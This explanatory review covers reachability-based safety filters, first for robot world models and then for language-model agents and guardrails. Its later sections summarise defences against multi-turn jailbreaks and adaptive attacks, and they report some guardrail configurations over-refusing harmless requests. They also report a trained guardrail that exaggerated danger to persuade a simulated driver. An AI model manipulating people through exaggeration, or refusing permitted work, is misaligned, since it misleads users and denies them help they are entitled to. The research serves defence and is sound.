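In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) ran the safety calculation inside a model that a neural network had learned from video. They call the result a *latent safety filter*.

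### How the filter works

The first part is a *world model*, a network that predicts how the robot's surroundings will change after each action. Its encoder compresses the camera images and the arm's position readings into a list of numbers, the *latent state* z. A second component, which takes the place of the dynamics f in earlier cases, predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The training data for the bag were 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills.

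The second part is a failure classifier. Nakamura and colleagues labelled the recorded images by hand and trained a network ℓ(z) to give a negative number for a visible spill and a positive number otherwise. This is a margin function, except that the size of its output doesn't measure any physical distance.

The third part is the safety value function V. It follows the same recursion as for the braking car, with ℓ(z) as the margin and the world model's prediction as the next state. If the predictions are random, the method averages over them, which can hide failures. The latent state has far too many numbers for a grid, so a reinforcement learning program estimates V instead. It uses a discount that can make some doomed states look safe. The program trains on *imagined rollouts*, which start from a recorded image and continue with the world model's predictions, so the robot doesn't spill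 any real sweets at this stage. The program also learns a fallback policy that picks the action with the highest predicted value, so nobody has to demonstrate how to recover from a bad grip.

The last part is the switch. Fifteen times a second, the filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If V at that state is above a small threshold, the arm carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

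In one simulated sequence, an arm bumped two standing blocks hard enough to topple them. V was negative by step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't detect a failure until step 28, when they had fallen.

### A car, some blocks and a bag of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a problem with a known answer. A simulated car moving at a fixed speed had to avoid a round obstacle by steering alone. The filter received images and the car's heading, while a grid calculation supplied the true safe set. The learned V had an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 is perfect. This score combines the share of states labelled safe that are safe with the share of safe states that the filter labels safe. A network that learned from the car's true position and dynamics scored 0.987.

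The fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 states where the exact controller could, nearly as many as the network given the true state, which avoided it from 246.

In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, and the base policy had been trained with a penalty for toppling them. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with SQRL, a cost-based method that estimates the discounted risk of failure and rejects actions whose risk exceeds a chosen limit. Both used the same world model and classifier. Each row of the table gives results from 50 runs.

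| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter cut failures by 44%. It had 10 failures, about the same as the 11 under the stricter SQRL limit, but it finished 40 tasks, compared with SQRL's 4. The comparison covers only two settings of one cost-based method, so it is weak evidence about cost-based methods in general.

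The third test used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles. When a human operator steered the arm, the filter stopped sharp lifts by the closed end and slowed sideways movements. It did not interfere when the operator lifted the bag by its open end.

The same filter then supervised two learned policies. The weaker one had learned from demonstrations with a secretly sealed bag, so it lifted the bag by the wrong end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, a reduction of 63.6%. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet. With so few runs, the weaker policy's true failure rate under the filter could be from about 8% to 55%. The stronger policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

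Nakamura and colleagues also replayed a recorded unsafe lift with bags that were not in the training data. The filter prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, and from a red one on a black cloth. It failed with the stiffer bags of two kinds of M&M's. In one of these trials, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it. They suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects, but that the model still predicted they would move like Skittles bags.

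Others have since taken the method beyond robot arms. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) tests it on a walking humanoid robot that has to avoid obstacles.

### What the guarantee covers

Even a perfectly computed V would prove only that some policy keeps the classifier's output positive in the world model's predictions. That guarantee applies to the real bag only if the predictions are right, the latent state contains everything that matters for safety, and the classifier detects every spill. In practice, V is also an approximation.

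The networks in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* could only lower a measured distance, but a latent filter also learns the margin, so an error can make even a visible failure look safe. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, accordingly describes latent filters as valuable empirical safeguards that lack strict guarantees.

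Gaps in the training data can make a filter too cautious or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of the car's training data, the filter classified failure as unavoidable in states where only a right turn could prevent it. If the data leaves out a hazard, the filter can allow unsafe actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) says that an inaccurate predicted future can make an unsafe action "appear acceptable".

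### Situations missing from the training data

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on data that never showed a simulated car entering a certain forbidden region. When they used the model to predict a drive into that region, the car in the predicted images jumped to a safe place. A value function that learns from such predictions will rate the drive as safe.

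The UNISafe filter trains several networks to predict the same next latent state. Their predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce. UNISafe adds every transition on which the predictions differ too much to the failure set, so V also becomes negative in states from which the robot can't avoid such transitions. The check has to consider the action as well as the state, because a wrongly predicted state can look ordinary.

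Seo and colleagues set the threshold by *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out examples to limit how often new examples from the same source will exceed it. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but can't limit missed hazards, since there are no examples of unseen hazards to calibrate on.

In simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Over 1,000 starting positions, it failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe overrode the policy 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the original filter, and left 8% of tasks unfinished, compared with 1%. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 recorded collapses of a real Jenga tower, and UNISafe prevented more of them than the original filter did.

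Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) put a slippery patch in a simulated car's path, where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low inside the patch, and the car hit an obstacle while using UNISafe.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next camera image. As this prediction error grows, their filter considers a wider range of latent states around each new prediction and uses the lowest V among them. In the slippery patch, the error rose at once and the filter steered the car away in time.

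They then compared four filters over 480 runs on a real arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the world model received images that were two-thirds of a second old, the best competing filter prevented half as many failures as theirs. UNISafe did well when the tomato was jerked out of the pan. In a separate simulation with altered conditions, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

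The new filter can respond only after a prediction has gone wrong, and by then the robot may already be in a state from which it can't avoid failure. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter gives no formal safety guarantee. They do prove an upper bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the range the filter considers, but the bound is weak. With their hardware settings, it is at least 45% of time steps, and it is guaranteed to hold for only three in four trajectories.

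### Real states that look alike

More data of the same kind won't help if the sensors can't detect the danger. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had an arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated, but an ordinary colour camera shows little about temperature. The filter left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials with that camera alone, but lifted it every time when it also had a thermal camera.

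A third version used the thermal camera only during training, when the world model had to predict thermal images from colour ones. This version also lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though often earlier than necessary. It had learned that lifting cools the wax, but it still couldn't determine how hot the wax was.

In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. Over 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. The version with a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake once. The researchers then used conformal prediction to choose stricter thresholds, after which both versions spilled in 14% of trials with a full bottle. The added caution made up for the camera-only version's missing information, but that version then refused many safe actions.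 It allowed the harmless tilt of an empty bottle in only 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the version with touch.

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct an extreme case in which a latent model predicts perfectly and always indicates safety while the physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe. No monitor that reads only the latent state can detect this. If the hidden part of the motion dies down by itself, a guarantee can carry over to the real system, but it needs one margin for prediction errors and another for differences in safety between states that look alike.

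Sometimes the images contain the information but the encoder discards it. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a ball in a simulated maze with one movable block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. They compared three sources of information for the filter, setting the threshold for each to let through about 2% of dangerous actions.

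| What the filter reads | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Dangerous actions involving the block let through | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's latent state | 0% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The same, with safety labels added to the world model's training | 10% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 86% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

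The first filter met its 2% target even though it could not detect the block. Most dangerous actions involved the walls, which it could avoid by knowing the ball's position, so its failures with the block did not push it over the target. With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as with no filter but touched walls more often than with the other two filters. These results come from one maze and one world model.

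### When the classifier is wrong

Every later step relies on the classifier's definition of failure. If the classifier misses some kind of spill, V counts trajectories that end in such a spill as safe, and further practice in the world model will not correct this. If it classifies a harmless state as a failure, V also counts every state that inevitably leads there as unsafe.

Accuracy can be high despite such errors when failures are rare. In the wax task, a simple classifier that used the encoded colour images was right 87% of the time. When the researchers gave safe and overheated wax equal weight, its accuracy was only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

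Even a correct classifier's output jumps at the edge of the failure set. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that this leaves V almost flat until the last moment. V then can't be used to rank the safe actions, so it is of little use to a filter that makes the smallest sufficient correction, like the one in the cruise-control example. They penalised steep changes in the classifier's output during training, which needed no extra labels. They also trained V on actions from both the task policy and the fallback policy, because the filter has to evaluate both.

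The open-bag test used 60 runs per filter. Without a filter, the arm spilled sweets in 62% of runs and lifted the bag safely in the other 38%. All the filters prevented every spill, but a switching filter lifted the bag in only 38% of runs and stalled in the rest. The smallest-correction filter did no better with an ordinary classifier, but it lifted the bag safely in 80% of runs with the smoother classifier.

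### Choosing the constraint at run time

A latent filter normally protects against one kind of failure, fixed during training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose the failure by giving the filter an image of it, such as objects in a particular part of a table. The margin then measures how different the current latent state is from the latent state of that image. Raw similarity between latent states was a poor guide, so Agrawal and colleagues trained a small extra network to make similarity reflect the distance between objects. They trained V with randomly chosen recorded images as the failure to avoid, so that it would work for many different images.

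On the simulated car, this filter had an F1 score of 0.971 over 50 obstacles, compared with 0.980 for a filter trained for a single obstacle. The scores look close because most states in the test are safe. The adaptable filter labelled 8.2% of doomed states as safe, twice the other filter's 4.1%.

Agrawal and colleagues also had a real arm sweep small objects across a table, and compared their adaptable filter with three fixed ones, each trained for a different forbidden region. When they chose a new region between two of these, only the adaptable filter detected the danger. However, they claim that it works only for pictures that were in the world model's training data.

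## Language-model agents: harmless-looking steps and later consequences

A robot arm that grips a bag by the wrong end can make a spill unavoidable before any sweets fall out. A chatbot's reply can similarly lead to harm later in a conversation. In an example from *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024), a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot suggests getting a bowl. The child picks a metal one and later puts it in the microwave. Bajcsy and Fisac use this example to argue that a chatbot's output can't be judged in isolation, because the harm depends on what the user does next. A filter that checks each reply for harmful content would let the suggestion through, while one that considered the child's possible responses would have changed it to a microwave-safe bowl.

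*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) applies the argument to *agents*, language models that act for a user, for example by making purchases or steering a vehicle. One of its examples is a shopping assistant that has to keep the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. Suppose the balance is $1,500 and the cost of living is $1,200. Seven purchases of $50 would take the balance too low, although each one looks ordinary. The agent can still prevent this by not making the seventh. But if it commits the user to paying $40 a month for a year, with no way to cancel, and the user's income only just covers living costs, the balance will fall to $1,020 whatever the agent does next, even though it is still $1,500 that day.

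### The state behind the text

A language-model agent reads text, such as a web page or a description of a road, and writes text that software or a person turns into an action. Pandya and colleagues therefore use two states. The world state s includes facts such as the true bank balance. The internal state z, which the language model computes from its recent observations and outputs, is much like the latent state in the robot arm's world model.

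They define failure by the world state, so no wording counts as a failure in itself. The margin is the balance minus the cost of living, or the distance to the nearest obstacle. The maximal safe set now consists of internal states, and its value function satisfies a familiar recursion:

V(z) = max over outputs of [ min{ margin(next s), average of V(next z) } ]

The average, which covers the different things the agent might observe next, can again hide a rare failure.

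Bajcsy and Fisac also include the person's beliefs and intentions in the full state. Their recursion takes a minimum over the person's possible responses, which makes the conversation a game like the one between two aircraft. The designer decides which responses to allow and might, for example, exclude those in which the person knowingly does something dangerous.

A *guardrail* is a mechanism that checks a language model's inputs or outputs while people are using it. Both papers propose guardrails that work as safety filters, with a monitor and a fallback policy.

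Bajcsy and Fisac prove that such a filter prevents failure forever if the monitor is accurate and the starting state passes its check. This holds for anything the main model proposes and any allowable responses from the person. However, the theorem defines failure by what the AI infers from its internal state. If that state leaves out the possibility that the bowl is metal, the microwave can catch fire even though the theorem holds.

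### Refusing is also an action

Most guardrails block an output when they detect a problem, and the agent then does nothing. Pandya and colleagues point out that doing nothing can cause an accident, for instance if an agent refuses to steer a car speeding toward an obstacle.

The simulated car in the experiments shows how quickly this can happen. It moves at a constant 10 m/s, its tightest turn has a radius of 12 metres, and the agent chooses a direction every half second. Suppose a round obstacle with a radius of 10 metres lies straight ahead, with its nearest point 12 metres away. If the agent steers as hard as it can now, the car clears the obstacle by about 3 metres. If the agent refuses and the car continues straight, the obstacle is only 7 metres away at the next decision, and even the tightest turn hits it. The refusal contains no harmful text, but after it the car can no longer avoid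 a collision.

Refusing is safe when doing nothing keeps the situation from getting worse. It usually works for a request for dangerous instructions, but not for a car that cannot stop or an over-budget shopping cart that is about to go through checkout.

### Driving, shopping and giving advice

Pandya and colleagues built a guardrail called ReGuard by retraining Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, with reinforcement learning. The training signal came from simulated outcomes, such as the distance to an obstacle, and the training used the discounted recursion with γ = 0.99. Such training usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which keeps the text sensible. Because this penalty would have shifted the zero threshold that separates safe states from doomed ones, Pandya and colleagues replaced it with a restriction to words that the original model considered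 likely.

In the driving test, the agent received a written description of the car's position, the obstacles and the track edges, and chose to steer left, right or straight. Pandya and colleagues chose driving because they could compare the results with those of a filter that had the car's true position. They do not recommend that language models drive cars. The table shows what happened when each policy controlled the car by itself.

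| Policy | Training signal | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with the true position | simulated outcomes | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| One-step policy | a judge that was given the right answers | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | simulated outcomes | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step policy | a language model's own judgement | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | none for this task | 39.5% | 59.4% |
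| GPT-4o | none for this task | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Training the one-step policy on a correct signal instead of an incorrect one nearly doubled its success rate. A small model can therefore learn to drive safely from text if its feedback reflects what happens later. The GPT results are weaker evidence of what general-purpose models can do, because GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and newer models are much stronger.

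ReGuard also predicted whether any action could still keep the car safe, with an F1 score of 0.99, compared with 0.29 for GPT-5. It was much worse at judging particular actions. It approved 99% of the actions from which its fallback policy could recover, but also 44% of those from which the policy could not. Pandya and colleagues attribute this to overestimating the fallback policy's ability to recover. The discount may contribute, since it can make states look safe when failure is already unavoidable.

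Used as a filter for three other language models of increasing size, ReGuard raised the share of successful drives for all three without retraining. The comparison was a monitor in the style of Llama Guard, a widely used guardrail, trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. This monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it intervened, an option a real car does not have. Drives succeeded no more often with it than with no guardrail.

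The one-step policies did not help much as fallbacks, even the one that had reached the goal in 81.9% of drives. The monitor detected danger only one step ahead, often too late to recover. ReGuard's monitor and fallback policy learned together, so the monitor could intervene while the fallback still had time to work. But the Llama Guard comparison tests one-step crash prediction, not how well ordinary content classifiers do the job they were designed for.

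The shopping test gave the agent a cart, a budget of $50 and a limited number of steps before checkout. The budget can become impossible to meet well before checkout. Suppose the cart totals $92, the agent can remove three more items, and the most expensive ones cost $20, $15 and $8. Removing those three leaves $49. If the agent first removes a $4 item, the lowest total it can reach is $53.

ReGuard and GPT-4o each finished under budget from seven of eight starting carts, while the Llama models without special training did so from four or five. With only eight carts, this is weak evidence that the training was necessary, although ReGuard is a much smaller model than GPT-4o.

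In the third test, the guardrail gave written advice to another language model, which played a driver. One version of this driver followed only advice that sounded urgent. The table compares the driver alone with the driver with ReGuard, which gave advice only when the driver's intended action seemed unsafe.

| Simulated driver | Succeeded alone | Succeeded with advice | Failed alone | Failed with advice |
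|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
| Follows only urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% |

ReGuard received the correct steering action with each request, so the test measured its ability to persuade the driver, not to find a safe route. For the second driver, ReGuard emphasised the danger and put the recommended action in capital letters. The training rewarded only safe driving, so it did not discourage exaggeration. Bajcsy and Fisac warn that systems that model how people respond could also manipulate those people.

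### Looking ahead within a reply

Other researchers apply reachability to a language model as it writes. The model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Each token changes the model's *hidden state*, the numbers it computes internally, so a reply is a trajectory through these states. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) compares a harmful response to a robot hitting an obstacle, because nothing that happens later can undo either failure.

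Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, trained a network to predict from the hidden state whether a reply would become offensive. An existing classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, supplied the margin. The monitor predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, so a flagged state is unsafe under the current policy but may still be recoverable. The method can therefore also try to steer the model back. When the value is too low, it tests small random changes to the hidden state and applies the one with the highest value.

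One version was trained on the worst moment of each reply, which corresponds to a backward reachable tube, and another on the final moment only, which corresponds to a backward reachable set. On gpt-oss-20b, the largest of the five models tested, the first version raised the alarm at token 12 on average and the second at token 29. Across the five models, the first version gave 7 to 10 tokens of warning.

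On Llama2-7b, that version flagged 98% of offensive replies but also 25% of harmless ones. About 14% of the model's replies to one set of test prompts were offensive, and at that rate about six in ten flagged replies would be harmless.

Steering made between 54% and 85% of otherwise offensive replies inoffensive, depending on the model. The same tweet classifier scored the results, so the method may partly have learned to produce text that this classifier rates as inoffensive. The steered text was also less closely related to the prompt. For example, in one reply, a description of a violent crime was replaced by a question about how the reader would feel as a snowstorm.

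Karnik and Bansal assume that the language model always picks the most likely next token. In practice, models often choose at random among likely tokens, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues estimate the chance that this sampling produces a harmful reply. They build a tree of likely continuations, classify the reply at the end of each branch, and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones. All four models they tested refused all 100 harmful requests when set to always pick the most likely token. But the estimated chance of a harmful continuation was 0.4% for the two Qwen2.5 models and 21% for Mistral-7B, so a single safe reply is weak evidence of how close a model is to an unsafe one.

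*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned barrier function instead. If the hidden state leaves the region that the function classifies as safe, the method applies the smallest change that moves it back quickly enough. The filter in the cruise-control example made the same kind of correction, but it acted before the car left the safe set. A higher setting of α let the car brake later, whereas here it forces a faster return.

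Across nine kinds of attack on four models, average success rates ranged from 6% to 51% without BarrierSteer and were at most 1.3% with it. The success rate of an attack designed to adapt to defences fell from 72% to 2% on Llama2-7B, but only from 70% to 53% on Gemma-2-9B. Each correction took 2.4 milliseconds, compared with at least 140 for the closest competing method.

Tran and colleagues report that the models remained about as useful as before. Their figures mostly support this, but Qwen2-1.5B's score on mathematical word problems fell from 25% to 13%. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 made the same model refuse 77% of harmless test requests, up from 29%. The theory assumes that the correction can move the hidden state in any direction, and it covers only the next step. Tran and colleagues accept that it gives no strict guarantee about the text.

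### Safety across a conversation

A reply can be harmless and still leave the conversation in a state where a plausible next question will draw out a harmful answer. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, try to prevent this by treating each exchange as one time step. They convert the messages into lists of numbers and train a network to predict how the state of the conversation changes. A second network h predicts whether the next exchange will be unsafe. Their barrier function is

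φ(x) = max over plausible next questions q of h(x, q) + η

where x is the state of the conversation and η is an extra safety margin. Hu and colleagues use the opposite sign from the one used here, so a negative φ means that no plausible question leads to harm. The filter blocks a question before it reaches the language model if h is too high.

Because nobody can list every plausible question, Hu and colleagues assume during training that the questions in recorded attacks are the worst possible ones. A new kind of attack may violate this assumption.

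An outside test suggests that this matters. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) tested the barrier against seven kinds of attack that unfold over several messages. On average, the attacks succeeded 50.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% without a defence, but the rate was 7.5% for two of the attacks and more than 85% for two others. Miah and colleagues had a rival method of their own, so they may not have chosen the best settings for the barrier, but poor settings alone can hardly explain such large differences between attacks.

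Their method trains the language model to review the conversation before each reply, look for signs of manipulation, and compare an innocent explanation with a hostile one. The model then answers fully, answers with limits, or declines. The method does not predict future states. In tests, the model almost never declined at the first message of an attack, but it declined 76% of the time by the seventh. The table rows for the other methods come from the same tests.

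| Defence | Average attack success | Harmless but sensitive requests answered in full |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard, adapted to conversations | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| Barrier function | 50.6% | 87.5% |
| STAIR, another method that reasons before answering | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| Method of Miah and colleagues | 14.5% | 93.3% |

The drawback is that the model had to write extra reasoning before each reply, about 250 tokens in ordinary conversations and about 520 during attacks. So far, carefully reading the earlier turns of a conversation has protected it better than this learned prediction of how it will continue.

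A defence can also change an answer instead of blocking it. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) uses a second model to monitor the conversation. When this model detects a risk, it adds a warning to the user's message, and the main model writes a revised reply.

### Scoring whole trajectories

A test of single replies cannot detect harm that develops over several steps. In one example from *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a model gave a safe answer to a single question but drifted into unsafe advice over four messages with the same purpose. *SaFeR-Steer* therefore also measures how long a conversation stays safe.

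For agents, the final message can be especially misleading. *TRACE* (2026), a separate paper on compressing long records of agents' actions, notes that an agent may gain extra permissions or leak data in an intermediate step and still end with a harmless-looking reply. According to *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026), safety tests have shifted towards *trajectory-level* evaluation, which examines everything an agent did with its tools.

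*ATBench* (2026) is a benchmark of this kind. It contains 1,000 trajectories, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, averaging nine turns each. The agents use nearly 2,000 tools, and some risks take effect only several steps after their cause. *StepGuard* (2026) uses ATBench to test whether a guard model can judge a completed trajectory as a whole. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which looks for signs of harm in a language model's internal states, uses six such benchmarks. It tests a detector on each benchmark after training it on the other five, because the benchmarks follow different safety policies and the detector could otherwise just learn one policy's labels.

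These benchmarks correct the mistake of judging steps separately, but they don't measure persistent safety. A guard that labels every completed trajectory correctly may still detect the danger too late to prevent it. A recorded trajectory also doesn't show when failure became unavoidable, because it contains only the actions the agent took. To find that point, a researcher would have to return to each step and try other actions in a working copy of the environment. The tests can also miss harms that nobody anticipated, because they depend on experts to write the scenarios and the rules for what counts as a violation.

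### How far the analogy with control holds

The drone and the braking car had known equations of motion. In one respect a language model is even easier to predict, because anyone with a copy can run it and see what it would write next. It is harder to predict how people, websites and other software will respond to that text. The analogy with the drone and the car therefore works better for the words of a single reply than for the consequences in the world that motivated Bajcsy and Fisac.

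People's actions are also harder to bound than vehicles' movements. The car ahead can only brake so hard, but there is no similar limit on what a user may do after reading a message. If the designer assumes that users might do anything, hardly any conversation is safe, since a child could put a metal bowl in the microwave whatever the chatbot recommends. If the designer excludes careless users, the safety guarantee no longer covers that child. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using language models to predict which user responses are plausible, but the guarantee would not cover an unlikely response that the prediction omits.

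The failure set raises a different problem. Everyone agrees on whether a car has hit a wall, but people disagree about what is offensive, and a chatbot may have no way of observing that it has hurt someone. Bajcsy and Fisac list four sources for a definition of failure:

- rules that society or the designers set in advance
- common sense, which a language model may have learned from its training data
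- direct feedback from a user, for example about a severe allergy
- needs that the system infers from a user's behaviour

In one example of common sense, GPT-4 was given a conversation in which a chatbot had helped a user microwave popcorn in a covered bowl. GPT-4 responded that the bowl might not be microwave-safe and that steam could build up. This is one anecdote, and GPT-4 was asked to look for harm after the conversation had ended. None of the four sources settles what to do when people's needs conflict.

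Pandya and colleagues use simulators in place of the missing equations, but acknowledge that many tasks have no reliable simulator. A simulated shop can add up prices exactly, but a simulated user is only another model. The driver-assistance test by Pandya and colleagues involved no real people. Each version of ReGuard protects against only one fixed kind of failure, and training took 66 to 150 hours on a single graphics processor. Pandya and colleagues give no formal guarantee, and Bajcsy and Fisac expect guarantees for such systems to remain statistical for the foreseeable future.

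### When checking the text is enough

Some outputs are harmful in themselves. If a user asks for instructions for building a bomb, the failure happens when the instructions reach the user. A guardrail can check the complete answer before releasing it, without predicting what the user will do. In reachability terms, the designer has put the text in the failure set, and withholding the answer is a fallback policy that always works.

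Content checks are also easier to build because they need labelled examples but no simulator or model of human behaviour, and one classifier can cover many subjects. Tran and colleagues trained separate barriers for 14 categories of harm and combined them, which cut the rate of harmful replies from 23% to 0.9%. Predicting consequences for all 14 would require a way to simulate each kind of harm.

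Content checks are weak when the harm depends on context, as with the metal bowl or the monthly payments. An agent that can spend money or steer a vehicle therefore needs a monitor that predicts outcomes and a fallback other than silence. A chatbot that only answers questions can rely more on content checks, but not entirely, since the child with the bowl was talking to such a chatbot.
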